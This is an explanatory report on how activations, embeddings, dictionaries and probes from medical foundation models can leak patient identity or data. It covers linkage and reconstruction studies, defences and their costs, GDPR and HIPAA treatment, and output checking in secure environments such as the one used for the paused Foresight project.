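### Matching brain scans to the same person

An attacker who cannot reconstruct a scan may still be able to tell whose it is. *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) tested five public encoders on two collections of repeated brain scans. OASIS-2 covers 150 people with two to five sessions each, and MIRIAD covers 69 people with up to 12 scans each. None of the encoders had been trained on these scans or to recognize individuals.

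The researchers treated each scan in turn as the released one, computed its embedding and looked for the most similar embedding among all the other scans in the collection. The linkage rate is the share of scans whose nearest match came from the same person. They separately trained a classifier to predict each person's recorded sex from the embedding and scored it by balanced accuracy, which weights women and men equally.

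| Encoder | Linkage, OASIS-2 | Linkage, MIRIAD | Sex, OASIS-2 | Sex, MIRIAD | Sex, trained on one collection and tested on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | 92.1% | 99.7% | 67.7% | 69.5% | 47.8% and 51.3% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | 66.5% | 97.9% | 70.1% | 77.9% | 50.0% and 61.7% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | 57.6% | 98.2% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 50.3% and 63.5% |
| DINO-ViT | 82.4% | 98.7% | 78.9% | 87.2% | 51.5% and 54.6% |
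| SAM-Med3D | 13.9% | 89.6% | 86.3% | 88.5% | 81.0% and 78.6% |
| Guessing | 0.7% | 1.4% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

DINO-ViT was trained on ordinary photographs, but on OASIS-2 its embeddings link brain scans better than those of two encoders trained on brain MRI. SAM-Med3D, which was trained to outline organs, has the lowest linkage rates, but its embeddings are among the most revealing of sex. A hospital that chose an encoder for its low linkage rate could therefore expose more about patients' other attributes, such as sex.

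Much of the linkage comes from the anatomy itself. When Bajar and colleagues replaced the embeddings with 15 conventional measurements of brain structure, they still linked 75.0% of the OASIS-2 scans and 99.9% of the MIRIAD scans. Researchers have long shared tables of such measurements, so the risk is not unique to embeddings.

The laboratory set-up favours the attacker in several ways. Every released scan had at least one match in the collection, whereas a real attacker would not know whether the person was there. A hospital archive may hold many thousands of patients, so a stranger's brain is more likely to be the closest match. MIRIAD also has many repeat scans, some taken only two weeks apart. When the researchers limited it to two to five scans per person, SAM-Med3D's linkage rate fell from 89.6% to 62.5%, although the other four models stayed above 91%.

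All the matches were also within one collection. Bajar and colleagues describe an attacker who tries to link scans from one clinic to embeddings from another, but they did not test linkage across collections. Their results for sex suggest that changing collections could greatly affect linkage, since four of the five encoders fell to near chance in at least one direction.

In *Revealing Eye-dentity*, Seibel, Brügge and colleagues (2026) tested embeddings of retinal scans within one device and across devices, and concluded that they can be used to re-identify people.

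An attacker also needs a brain scan of the target, and the target's name if the aim is re-identification. An attacker with such a scan already has sensitive medical data about the target, and gains whatever information the publisher attached to the embedding, such as a diagnosis or memory test results.

### Disputed results for chest X-rays

Chest X-rays can also identify people, at least when someone trains a network for the purpose. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) built a network that judged whether two X-rays showed the same person. Its AUC, the chance that it rates a random same-person pair as more similar than a random pair from two people, was 0.994. However, the network worked from the images, not from embeddings made for another purpose.

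Nebbia, Kumar and colleagues (2025) did use such embeddings in *Re-identification of patients from imaging features extracted by foundation models*. They re-identified 25.9% of patients from chest X-rays, 40.3% from photographs of the retina and 46.3% from cross-sectional eye scans. In a 2026 reply, Engelmann and colleagues attributed these results to near-identical images, not to the models. Almost any comparison method will match two images taken during the same visit on the same machine. Part of this objection doesn't apply to the brain MRI study because its scans come from separate sessions, often years apart.

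Activations from a general-purpose encoder may reveal very little about chest X-rays. *Keyed Nonlinear Transform* (Lee and Kim, 2026) used an encoder trained on everyday photographs to look for each patient's X-ray among those of 500 patients. The nearest match was correct 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing. Lee and Kim had no labeled pairs to train a better matching method, so 1.3% is a low estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve.

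Researchers also disagree about how worried to be. According to AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes*, a group led by Rui Santos wrote in March 2026 that several factors already limit re-identification through such models, and that design safeguards and rules on use would reduce it further. The wide range of results supports measuring the risk for the particular encoder and patients before a release. Bajar and colleagues note that a hospital with repeat scans can run their linkage test itself.

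### Identifying people from DNA embeddings

In *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?*, Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer (2026) attacked the DNA models Evo 2, Nucleotide Transformer v2 (NTv2) and DNABERT-2. DNA is a sequence built from four chemical letters, and each model computes an activation for every letter or short group of letters. The researchers averaged the activations for each stretch of DNA into one embedding, as is common in genomics.

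They trained a decoder for each model on stretches of the public human reference genome and tested it on other stretches of 10 to 100 letters. They scored each reconstruction by the number of single-letter corrections it needed:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{corrections}}{\text{length of the longer sequence}}$$

One wrong letter in 25 gives a score of 0.96, and random guessing gives 0.34 to 0.44, depending on sequence length. For 25-letter sequences, the average score was 0.997 for Evo 2, 0.979 for NTv2 and 0.528 for DNABERT-2. At 100 letters, the averages for Evo 2 and NTv2 fell to about 0.67.

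An accurate reconstruction often contains nothing personal, because people's DNA is nearly identical. Kreuer and colleagues took 15,000 stretches of 25 letters from participants in the 1000 Genomes Project, a public collection of people's DNA. Of these stretches, 14,647 matched the reference genome exactly. Another 338 contained a personal variant and had not appeared in the decoders' training data. The researchers perfectly reconstructed 96.4% of those 338 from Evo 2 embeddings, 73.4% from NTv2 and none from DNABERT-2.

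To identify a person, they reconstructed stretches from $k$ places in that person's genome and compared them with the DNA of 1,000 candidates, one of whom was the right person. Each candidate $c$ got a total score:

$$S(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i(c)$$

Here $q_i(c)$ is the similarity between the reconstruction at place $i$ and the candidate's own DNA there. Summing over places lets weak evidence accumulate. Suppose the right candidate scores higher than a wrong one by $\delta$ per place on average, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the places are roughly independent, the lead after $k$ places is about $k\delta$, with standard deviation about $\sqrt{k}\,\sigma$. The ratio of the lead to its standard deviation grows with $\sqrt{k}$, so four times as many places double it.

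This helps explain why a model can resist reconstruction and still reveal people's identities. The table shows the smallest number of places the researchers tested that was enough to identify the right person at least 99% of the time. They chose places where people commonly differ.

| Model | Attacker knows where in the genome each stretch belongs | Attacker has to work it out |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | 32 | 64 |
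| NTv2 | 32 | 128 |
| DNABERT-2 | 256 | Not achieved with 2,048 |

With randomly chosen places and known positions, the attack needed 512 places for Evo 2 and NTv2, and 4,096 for DNABERT-2.

As with the brain scans, the attacker must already have the candidates' DNA, including the target's. The attacker must also know which embeddings belong to the same person. Ancestry-testing companies, the police and some relatives have DNA data, so this is more plausible than having a stranger's MRI. People cannot change their DNA after a leak, and it also reveals information about relatives who never agreed to the release.

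Real embeddings may differ from those in the experiment. Kreuer and colleagues ran the identification test only on 25-letter stretches of DNA, while the research projects they cite used 70 or 100 letters. Longer stretches are harder to reconstruct but more likely to contain a personal variant, so it is hard to predict whether they would make identification easier or harder. The researchers found no documented case of a service releasing embeddings of patients' DNA.

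In a side experiment, decoders trained on different layers of DNABERT-2 reached a similarity at 25 letters of 0.72 for the third layer and 0.50 for the last. NTv2's middle layers also leaked more than its last one. Interpretability researchers often record middle layers, so a reassuring test of a model's final embeddings may not apply to the activations they release.

### Which features are active

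A publisher might try to reduce the risk by releasing sparse codes, or only a list of the features active for each patient. The closest evidence comes from split inference, where a phone or hospital computer runs the first part of a model and sends the activations to a server that runs the rest. Engineers often send only the largest activations to save bandwidth, and some have argued that this also protects privacy.

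Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026), in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, kept the largest 5% of the numbers in an activation and separated their values from their positions in the list. They trained a decoder to reconstruct the original image from each part and scored the results with SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. They also tried to match reconstructed faces to 211 people.

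| What the attacker sees | SSIM, small photographs | Correct person ranked first, faces |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 0.559 | 38.4% |
| Largest 5%, values and positions | 0.435 | 24.9% |
| Positions only | 0.428 | 24.5% |
| Values moved to random positions | 0.145 | 1.1% |
| Random positions, no values | 0.142 | 0.6% |

Removing the activation values barely affected reconstruction, while scrambling the positions eliminated nearly all of it. The attacker needs the first part of the model and a few similar images to train on. With 100 images, reconstruction from positions already scored 0.173, compared with 0.059 for an attack that used the model alone. An audit that tested only the model-only attack would have made the positions look safe.

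These experiments used photographs and the raw activations of image classifiers, not interpretability dictionaries. A position in a raw activation shows roughly where in the picture something appeared, but a dictionary feature's index does not, unless the publisher releases a separate code for each part of the image.

Even so, the finding suggests that deleting the numbers from a published sparse code and leaving the list of active features would protect patients very little. With 256 of MAIRA-2's 16,384 features active for a token, the number of possible combinations is enormous:

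$$\log_2 \binom{16384}{256} \approx 1{,}900 \text{ bits}$$

Picking one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15 bits. The 1,900 bits are an upper bound, since features are often active together, but a list of active features still has ample capacity to identify the word and much of its context.

If the publisher also releases feature labels, an attacker may not need to reconstruct anything. A list of active features that includes well-tested ones for surgical clips and a chest tube partly describes the patient. The description would be less reliable if it relied on the many MAIRA-2 features whose labels scored poorly.

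### Releasing only the weights of a dictionary or probe

All the attacks so far start from a particular patient's activation. Someone who downloads only a dictionary, transcoder or probe has no such activation to invert or match. The remaining risk is that the weights reveal something about the patients in the training data. *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020) makes the same distinction between information about the input and information about the training data.

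The usual test for the second kind is membership inference, in which an attacker who has a person's record tries to tell whether it was in the training set. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example if everyone in the training set had the same disease. A search for membership tests on the weights of dictionaries or probes found none, though some may exist.

The nearest evidence concerns whole diagnostic models. Hellmich (2026), writing for the Technical University of Munich, describes membership attacks on models trained on seven medical datasets, including images, heart recordings and health records. The attacks failed for a large proportion of the data, but the researchers could link some patients to the models with almost 100% certainty. According to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, earlier membership attacks had done no better than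 chance. A low average risk across all patients can therefore hide a serious risk to a few.

Larger models trained on health records can also memorize details of individual patients. According to MIT News, researchers who presented a paper at a 2025 conference recommend testing whether targeted prompts can extract these details and whether a leak would compromise a patient's privacy. A dictionary cannot answer prompts, so it would need a different form of this test.

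A probe has far fewer weights than a diagnostic model, but that does not make it safe in every case. When a researcher fits a linear probe with the standard penalty on large weights, the result is a weighted sum of the training activations:

$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i h_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation of patient $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is that patient's influence. With 50,000 patients, each one usually contributes very little. Some of Google's tuberculosis detectors were trained on 45 X-rays. With that few, a probe on 4,096 numbers can fit every patient's label perfectly, and each patient may leave a noticeable trace. An attacker who already had a patient's X-ray and the encoder could check whether the probe was unusually confident about it. How well this would work is unknown.

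Rare features, such as MAIRA-2's feature for a raised hemidiaphragm, are the most important to test in a dictionary. Before release, a laboratory could train two dictionaries, one with and one without data from a group of patients, and measure whether an attacker can tell which patients were included. On current evidence, releasing weights alone is much safer than releasing activations because the known attacks do not apply to weights alone, but nobody has shown that the weights reveal nothing.

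### Defences and what they cost

A defence has to remove the information that identifies the patient and keep the information that makes the activation useful. The two overlap, so no method can do both completely. Lee and Kim cite a proof by Xiao and colleagues that any encoding that keeps data useful must leak something about it.

Averaging is the simplest defence, but the experiments show that averaging within one patient's data is not enough. The DNA embeddings were already averages over a whole stretch of DNA. Two of the brain MRI encoders processed flat slices, and Bajar and colleagues averaged 20 or 30 slices per scan but still linked more than 98% of the MIRIAD scans. Google's search index of tissue slides also averages within a slide, so each average belongs to one patient.

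Averaging across many patients should hide individuals better, but none of these studies tested this. One reason for caution comes from genetics, where Homer and colleagues showed in 2008 that they could detect one person's DNA in a mixture from many people by adding up weak signals from many variants.

Adding random noise works only if there is enough of it. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SIPIT still recovers the exact text if the noise in each activation is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates:

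$$\lVert e_t \rVert < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the noise added at token $t$, and $\Delta_t$ is the smallest distance between the activations that any two different tokens would produce at that position. Noise above this bound removes the guarantee, but the attack may still succeed.

Lee and Kim measured how much adding more noise reduced performance on chest X-rays. They tested ordinary random noise and differential privacy, which adds enough noise to keep what the output can reveal about any one image within a limit called $\varepsilon$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ is stricter. Their own method, a keyed transform, shuffles the positions in the activation and passes the numbers through two random layers determined by a secret key.

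The paper reports one AUC for diagnosing 14 conditions and another for telling whether two X-rays came from the same patient. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the useful signal is the amount above that. Without any defence, the identity signal is 0.635 − 0.5 = 0.135. The keyed transform reduces it by 36%, to 0.086.

| Defence | Diagnosis AUC | Same-patient AUC | Diagnostic signal lost | Identity signal removed |
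|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.759 | 0.635 | – | – |
| Shuffling positions only | 0.759 | 0.624 | 0% | 8% |
| Random noise | 0.722 | 0.610 | 14% | 19% |
| Keyed transform | 0.749 | 0.586 | 4% | 36% |
| Differential privacy, $\varepsilon = 128$ | 0.591 | 0.519 | 65% | 86% |
| Differential privacy, $\varepsilon = 8$ | 0.508 | 0.497 | 97% | All |

The keyed transform offers the best compromise in this table but leaves almost two thirds of the identity signal in place. Lee and Kim write that it also leaks less identity information than differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 128$, but in their own figures differential privacy removed far more of the identity signal, along with most of the diagnostic value. Both researchers work for the company that developed the keyed transform, and they compared it with other methods on activations that leaked little identity information to begin with.

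The secret key also does little to prevent same-patient matching. When Lee and Kim used fixed, public random layers instead, the same-patient AUC was 0.590, almost the same as with the key. The key mainly prevents someone from undoing the transform. With a stolen key, they recovered activations in about 15 seconds per image, close enough to the originals to match 99.8% of them correctly.

Compressing the activation from 512 numbers per position to 128 reduced that figure to 28.8%. But it also lowered the AUC from 0.759 to 0.717 for chest X-ray diagnosis and from 0.925 to 0.811 for skin lesion classification.

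For sparse activations, Hoefler and colleagues found no defence that protected the images without greatly reducing accuracy. Randomizing the positions for every image stopped the leak but cut the classifier's accuracy on small photographs from about 50% to 16%. Using the same positions for every image stopped the positions from leaking information, but the values at those positions still revealed the image.

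Keyed transforms suit a hospital that sends activations to one server better than a laboratory that wants to publish them. Without the key, outside researchers could train a classifier on the published activations but could not apply it to new patients. They also could not use a dictionary trained on the original activations, because the transform changes the feature directions. An auditor who needed to do either would need the key, which would also let them recover close approximations of the original activations.

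## Health-data law and models that cannot leave secure environments

Before a hospital publishes a model's activations, it has to know whether the law treats them as personal data about its patients. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The GDPR gives health data extra protection and does not cover anonymous information. The classification also matters for records held in secure environments, where staff normally release only results that reveal nothing about individual patients.

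### The European test for trained models

In 2024 the Irish privacy regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's regulators, whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), it does not, and regulators have to decide case by case. They should accept that a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of each of these events is insignificant:

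- someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model
- someone obtains such data by querying the model, intentionally or not

Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They must take into account the cost and time of an attack, the available technology, and any other information the attacker may have.

The likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average is not enough. A diagnostic model that exposes only a few patients to membership attacks would probably fail this test.

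The test is harder to pass for public release than for internal use, because an unknown number of people can then try unknown methods. Filters on a model's answers reduce the second likelihood but not the first, since anyone who has the weights can bypass the filters.

The EDPB limits its opinion to models that result from training on personal data. A dictionary, transcoder or probe trained on activations that are personal data fits that description, even though it cannot answer questions. A file of activations does not result from training, so the ordinary definition of personal data applies. The file would not be exempt merely because people cannot read the numbers, since the EDPB considers that information can relate to a person even when only a machine can read it.

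Developers must support a claim of anonymity with documents. The EDPB suggests that regulators look at the ratio of training data to parameters, who tested the model and how, and the results. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it included. If the documents do not show that the developer took effective measures, a regulator can conclude that the developer breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted personal data. This is a problem for anyone publishing a dictionary today, because there seem to be no published membership tests on dictionary weights to cite.

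### The same file in different hands

The GDPR's definition of personal data does not settle whose ability to identify a person counts. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), which arose from the failure of a Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It sent some of them to the accountancy firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, with codes in place of names. Deloitte did not have the key to the codes.

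The Court of Justice of the EU held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it, according to its press release, *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025). If pseudonymisation prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data is not personal for that recipient. But the Single Resolution Board (SRB) still had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their comments, because that duty depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the comments.

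The court also held that an opinion is always closely linked to the person who expresses it. A radiology report contains a radiologist's opinion, so activations computed from the report may be personal data about the radiologist as well as the patient.

*Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Data Protection Report, explains that coded data stops being personal in a recipient's hands only if the recipient can neither undo the coding nor identify people by cross-checking with other information. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with random codes and sends embeddings of their brain scans to a university laboratory. If the laboratory has no other scans of these patients, the embeddings may not be personal data for the laboratory. If it also has a research collection that includes some of the same people, the linkage experiments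 on brain scans suggest that it could match those people across the two datasets.

A laboratory could lawfully treat the file as anonymous for its own work and still disclose personal data by posting it online. PPC Land's *Court clarifies personal data definition in pseudonymized transfers* quotes a passage about passing data on, in which the court treats people as identifiable if it "cannot be ruled out" that the new recipients have reasonable means of identifying them. An open download could reach a patient's employer, insurer or former partner, and one of them might have a scan of the patient.

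In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states' negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the existing definition instead, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. It would add wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own position, so the current definition and the court's reading of it still apply.

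### The two American routes

The US health privacy law HIPAA binds hospitals, insurers and other "covered entities", along with companies that handle data for them. It offers two ways to show that health information no longer identifies anyone, both described in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026). Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert documents that the risk of identification is very small. Under Safe Harbor, the more common route, the hospital removes 18 categories of identifiers and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.

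A file of activations contains no names or addresses, but the Safe Harbor categories also include biometric identifiers and any other unique identifying characteristic. An embedding that picks out the same person's brain from a collection more than 90% of the time works much like a fingerprint, but the law hasn't settled whether it counts as a biometric identifier.

The actual-knowledge requirement is weaker than it sounds because, under US Department of Health and Human Services guidance, a hospital's awareness of published re-identification studies does not count as actual knowledge about its own data. A hospital that ran the linkage test on its own embeddings and matched most patients would be in a worse position than one that never ran it. Safe Harbor therefore gives hospitals a reason not to test, whereas European developers need test results to support a claim of anonymity. Expert Determination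 avoids this problem because the expert has to assess the risk.

The table applies the three sets of rules to particular files. Regulators and courts have not ruled on any of these artifacts.

| Artifact | GDPR, published openly | GDPR, sent to one laboratory with the codes' key held back | HIPAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of every token in a report | Personal data if the model's weights are available, because attackers can recover text | Probably personal, since a laboratory with the model can do the same | Removing identifiers from the report first may satisfy Safe Harbor. An expert would have to consider inversion. |
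| Embeddings of brain scans | Probably personal | Perhaps not personal, if the laboratory has no matching scans | Uncertain because of the biometric category |
| Probe fitted to 50,000 patients | Probably anonymous, with a test to support it | Probably anonymous | Probably de-identified |
| Probe fitted to 45 patients | Uncertain | Uncertain | An expert should test it |
| Dictionary weights | Probably anonymous for most patients, but unproven for rare cases | The same, with fewer possible attackers | Probably meets Safe Harbor. An expert has little evidence to rely on. |

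The first row is less alarming for a collection like MIMIC-CXR, whose reports had already been de-identified. An attacker who recovers such a report still has to link it to a name. The possibility of that link may make the report personal data under the GDPR, but HIPAA may not cover it.

### A membership leak through pathology embeddings

All these rules divide data into categories, and Tonekaboni and colleagues argue that the categories miss differences in risk. They place each leak on two scales, one for what the attacker must already know about a patient and one for what the model then reveals, and illustrate them with six invented but realistic scenarios.

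In one example, a user asks an image generator for a brain MRI with a generic prompt and receives a near-copy of a real patient's scan. The user does not need to know anything about the patient. In another, a hospital's writing assistant completes one patient's discharge note with another patient's name and a doctor's phone number.

In the scenario closest to interpretability work, a developer publicly releases a pathology model trained on images from breast cancer patients. A researcher computes the embedding of a piece of a known patient's tissue slide. Compared with similar slides from outside the training set, the embedding's similarity scores and the model's confidence are unusually close to those for training images. The researcher concludes that the patient was probably in the training set, and therefore probably had breast cancer or was examined for it.

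Someone who already has a slide of a breast tumour learns little from this leak. It would matter more if the slide showed healthy tissue, or if the training set came from a trial for a particular treatment. Tonekaboni and colleagues measure a leak's severity by how much it adds to what someone with the slide already knows, and also consider who could plausibly get the slide.

Of the three artifacts, an open file of text activations is the most worrying, because an attacker can reconstruct reports from it without knowing anything about the patients. Embeddings of scans are less worrying, because the attacker usually needs a scan of the target. To attack a dictionary, someone would need the target's data and access to the original model, and would at most learn whether the target's data was used in training, unless the dictionary's labels quote patients' records.

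The framework has no numerical thresholds, so two assessors could classify the same release differently. It also focuses on leaks in ordinary use, while most of the known risks from activations involve deliberate attacks.

Tonekaboni and colleagues expect the organization that trained the pathology model to be the controller, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A researcher who tests whether a patient's data was used to train the model is usually only a recipient, but may take on more duties by systematically collecting or publishing the results. For example, an auditor who tested 10,000 patients and published the results would be creating new health data about them.

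The last scenario concerns permission rather than leakage. Patients agree to medical research, and years later a hospital contributes their records to a general-purpose model with commercial uses. Some patients then withdraw consent, but nobody can remove the influence of their records from the weights. A similar dispute has already stopped one of Britain's largest medical AI projects.

### Foresight

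Foresight is a generative model that predicts a patient's next medical events from earlier ones, much as ChatGPT predicts the next word (NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre, *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*). Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England. They worked inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment (NHS England, *Foresight AI case study*) and used Meta's language model Llama 2 (Ball, 2025, *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*).

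The argument for using a whole country's records is that smaller datasets leave people out. A supporter quoted by Medical Device Network at the launch mentioned minority groups and patients with rare diseases. These patients may also face the greatest privacy risk, because models are more likely to memorize unusual records.

The data included records from family doctors (GPs) that NHS England had collected for research on Covid-19. Pulse Today's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) did not know researchers were using these records to train an AI model. GPs are legally responsible for their patients' records. By the time the RCGP (2025) published its concerns on 4 June, the two bodies' joint committee had called for a pause and asked NHS England to refer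 itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's privacy regulator. NHS England then paused the project.

The doctors complained about permission, which a secure environment does not address. It controls who sees the data and what leaves, but researchers can still use the data inside it in ways that doctors and patients did not expect.

In July 2025 the campaign group medConfidential (2025) complained to the Information Commissioner that NHS England could not produce information showing that it had followed its own decision-making rules. A July 2026 copy of NHS England's page still listed the project as paused. The team has since released a preprint. *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (medConfidential, 2026) states that the preprint contains no outputs from the environment, because the team had not asked staff to check any before the pause. It adds that the project "has not been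 submitted for approval".

medConfidential therefore asks what the researchers' public claims of success were based on. Statements about what a model might do for patients do not require results from the environment, but measured performance would, and staff would have had to check the figures first.

Even if Foresight's training were found unlawful, some artifacts derived from it might still be usable. The EDPB considers that if a developer trains a model unlawfully but then demonstrably makes it anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect the model's later use. If personal data remains in the model, another organization that deploys it should check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. The EDPB's opinions do not bind British regulators, though the UK's definition of personal data is close to the EU's. By the EDPB's reasoning, a truly anonymous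 dictionary could be lawful to use even if the model behind it was trained unlawfully, though many GPs and patients would object.

### How staff check tables, and why models are harder

Staff of secure environments have well-tested rules for checking tables. The simplest is a minimum count, often 10, below which the researcher must hide or merge a cell. If a table shows two patients with a rare disease in one town, a neighbour might recognize them.

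Checkers also compare new tables with earlier ones. Suppose one table counts 34 patients under 65 with a raised hemidiaphragm, and another counts 33 under 64. Both counts meet the minimum, but subtracting one from the other reveals a single patient aged 64. A reader can also recover a hidden cell by subtracting the visible cells from the total.

For regressions, British checkers commonly require at least 10 residual degrees of freedom:

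$$d = n - k$$

Here $n$ is the number of records and $k$ is the number of values the researcher fitted. The rule prevents a researcher from fitting so many values that the results reproduce individual records. A linear probe with 4,097 values passes with 50,000 patients ($d = 45{,}903$) and fails with 45 patients ($d = -4{,}052$).

Trained models rarely fit these rules. A checker cannot read millions of weights or count the patients who influenced any one of them. Releasing some kinds of model could also release patients' data, because they store actual training records. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores all of them, and a support vector machine can store those closest to the boundary between two diagnoses.

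In 2022 GRAIMATTER, a British project led from the University of Dundee, published recommendations for releasing trained models from secure environments. It advised researchers to declare early that they intend to release a model, so that staff can plan for extra checks and make sure the project's permissions cover the release. It advised staff to find out whether that type of model stores training records, and to run simulated attacks before deciding whether to release it. If the risk is too high, staff can keep the model inside the environment and let outsiders send it a controlled number of queries.

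SACRO-ML is a set of free software tools that grew out of this work. During training, its "safe" versions of common models warn researchers about risky settings, such as those that may let a decision tree create a group of only one or two patients. After training, the tools simulate attacks that try to detect membership in the training data or infer a missing attribute, and they look for structural problems such as too few degrees of freedom. They produce a report that checkers can read without being machine learning specialists.

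Most of these attacks assume that the model is a classifier, which gives a probability for each diagnosis. A probe does this, so checkers could use the attacks to test one with few changes. Someone would have to adapt them for a sparse autoencoder, which gives no such probability.

### Checking a dictionary trained inside

Suppose a researcher trains a dictionary on Foresight's activations and asks to take it out of the secure environment. The checker would first need a list of everything in the package, which might include feature labels, example records, saved intermediate versions and statistics for each feature, as well as the weights. The examples would have to stay inside because they are patients' records. The statistics need the same rules as a table, because the highest activation of a feature belongs to one patient, just as the highest income in a table belongs to one person.

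The checker should ask how many patients' data activated each feature, since researchers usually report tokens. The sample from MAIRA-2's dictionary implies that the feature for a raised hemidiaphragm was active at about 11,000 training tokens. At roughly 220 tokens per case, these could come from anywhere between 50 cases and thousands. A feature activated by only three patients' data is like a table cell with a count of three, and the researcher could delete it before release.

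The checker needs to read the labels one by one. "Use of anticoagulants" is harmless, but a label that combines a rare syndrome, an unusual drug and a particular year might describe only one person. If a language model wrote the labels, that model must have run inside the environment, and the checker should search the labels for phrases copied from records.

The degrees-of-freedom rule does not give a clear answer for the weights. For MAIRA-2's dictionary, the answer depends on what counts as the data:

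| What counts as the data | Amount | Compared with 134 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | About 55,000 | Far too few |
| Tokens | 34.7 million | Too few |
| Individual numbers in the activations | 142 billion | About 1,060 for each weight |

The last comparison is the most favourable but the most misleading, because numbers from the same patient are closely related. The EDPB's suggestion to examine the ratio of training data to parameters has the same problem.

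A membership test would be more informative. The researcher sets aside some patients before training, and the checker then compares how well the dictionary reconstructs their activations with how well it does for patients in the training set. The split has to be by patient. If tokens from one person's record were in both groups, the test could miss a leak. For patient $p$ with $T$ tokens, the score could be the average reconstruction error:

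$$s_p = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - \hat h_t \rVert^2$$

A low score might only mean that the patient's history is ordinary. A stronger test, which SACRO-ML includes for classifiers, compares the score with those from models trained with and without that patient:

$$\Lambda_p = \frac{\Pr(s_p \mid p \text{ was in the training data})}{\Pr(s_p \mid p \text{ was left out})}$$

A ratio well above 1 suggests membership. The test takes a lot of compute because the checker needs many dictionaries to estimate the two probabilities, but training a dictionary takes far less compute than training Foresight.

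The checker should look at the test's average performance and also at the patients it flags most confidently. An attack might recognize 10% of members and wrongly flag 0.1% of everyone else. Among 10,000 people, 100 of them members, it would flag 10 members and about 10 others. Its average performance would look poor because it misses the other 90 members, but each person it flags would have about a 50% chance of being a member, up from 1%.

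Membership in Foresight's training data would reveal very little by itself, because the data covers almost everyone in England. Membership in the dictionary's training data would be more sensitive if that data came only from people with HIV or psychosis. The checker therefore has to know which patients' activations went into the dictionary, even when membership in the model's own training set is not sensitive.

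Outsiders cannot compute a patient's activations with Foresight, because the model has stayed inside the secure environment. However, if Foresight's internal activations still resemble those of Llama 2, which is publicly available, an attacker might use Llama 2 as a rough substitute. The researcher could check this by running the membership test with Llama 2's activations.

A dishonest researcher could also hide training data in a dictionary's weights deliberately. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov showed in 2017 that malicious training code can do this to a model with little loss of accuracy. A dictionary with 134 million weights could hold about 17 megabytes in the least significant bit of each weight, enough for more than 10,000 reports of 1,500 characters. A membership test might not detect this data. Rounding the weights would destroy data hidden this way, and staff could also retrain the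 dictionary themselves from code they had inspected.

As with tables, the checker has to consider earlier releases. If the researcher updates the dictionary after 200 patients opt out, someone could compare the two versions and look for features that changed. It is unknown how much this comparison would reveal, but a checker who approved each version separately would not consider it.

Even after passing all these checks, the dictionary might be of limited use outside the environment, where researchers would not have Foresight to run it with. medConfidential argues that "what leaves the environment is the new knowledge, not the large model itself". Keeping the dictionary inside may be a small loss, since the researcher could still export the checked labels, the number of patients behind each feature and the results of steering experiments. To verify these, an outside auditor would need an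 account inside the environment.

This compromise would not satisfy a researcher who wants to compare the directions themselves. An auditor inside the environment also depends on the environment's owner for access. NHS England's pause on Foresight's development would also have stopped an audit of the model, unless NHS England had made an exception.

### What the European Health Data Space will let researchers take out

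The European Health Data Space Regulation will make secure environments the normal way to use individual patients' records for research in the EU. It entered into force in March 2025, but most of its rules on research access apply only from 26 March 2029. For genetic and genomic data, clinical trial data and a few other categories, they apply from 26 March 2031.

Researchers and companies will apply for a permit from a national health data access body, which can approve training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including medical AI, among other purposes. Permit holders will work inside a secure environment and may download only non-personal data, including anonymised statistics. The access body must review each download request. Permit holders must publish their results within 18 months of finishing, and those results may contain only anonymous data.

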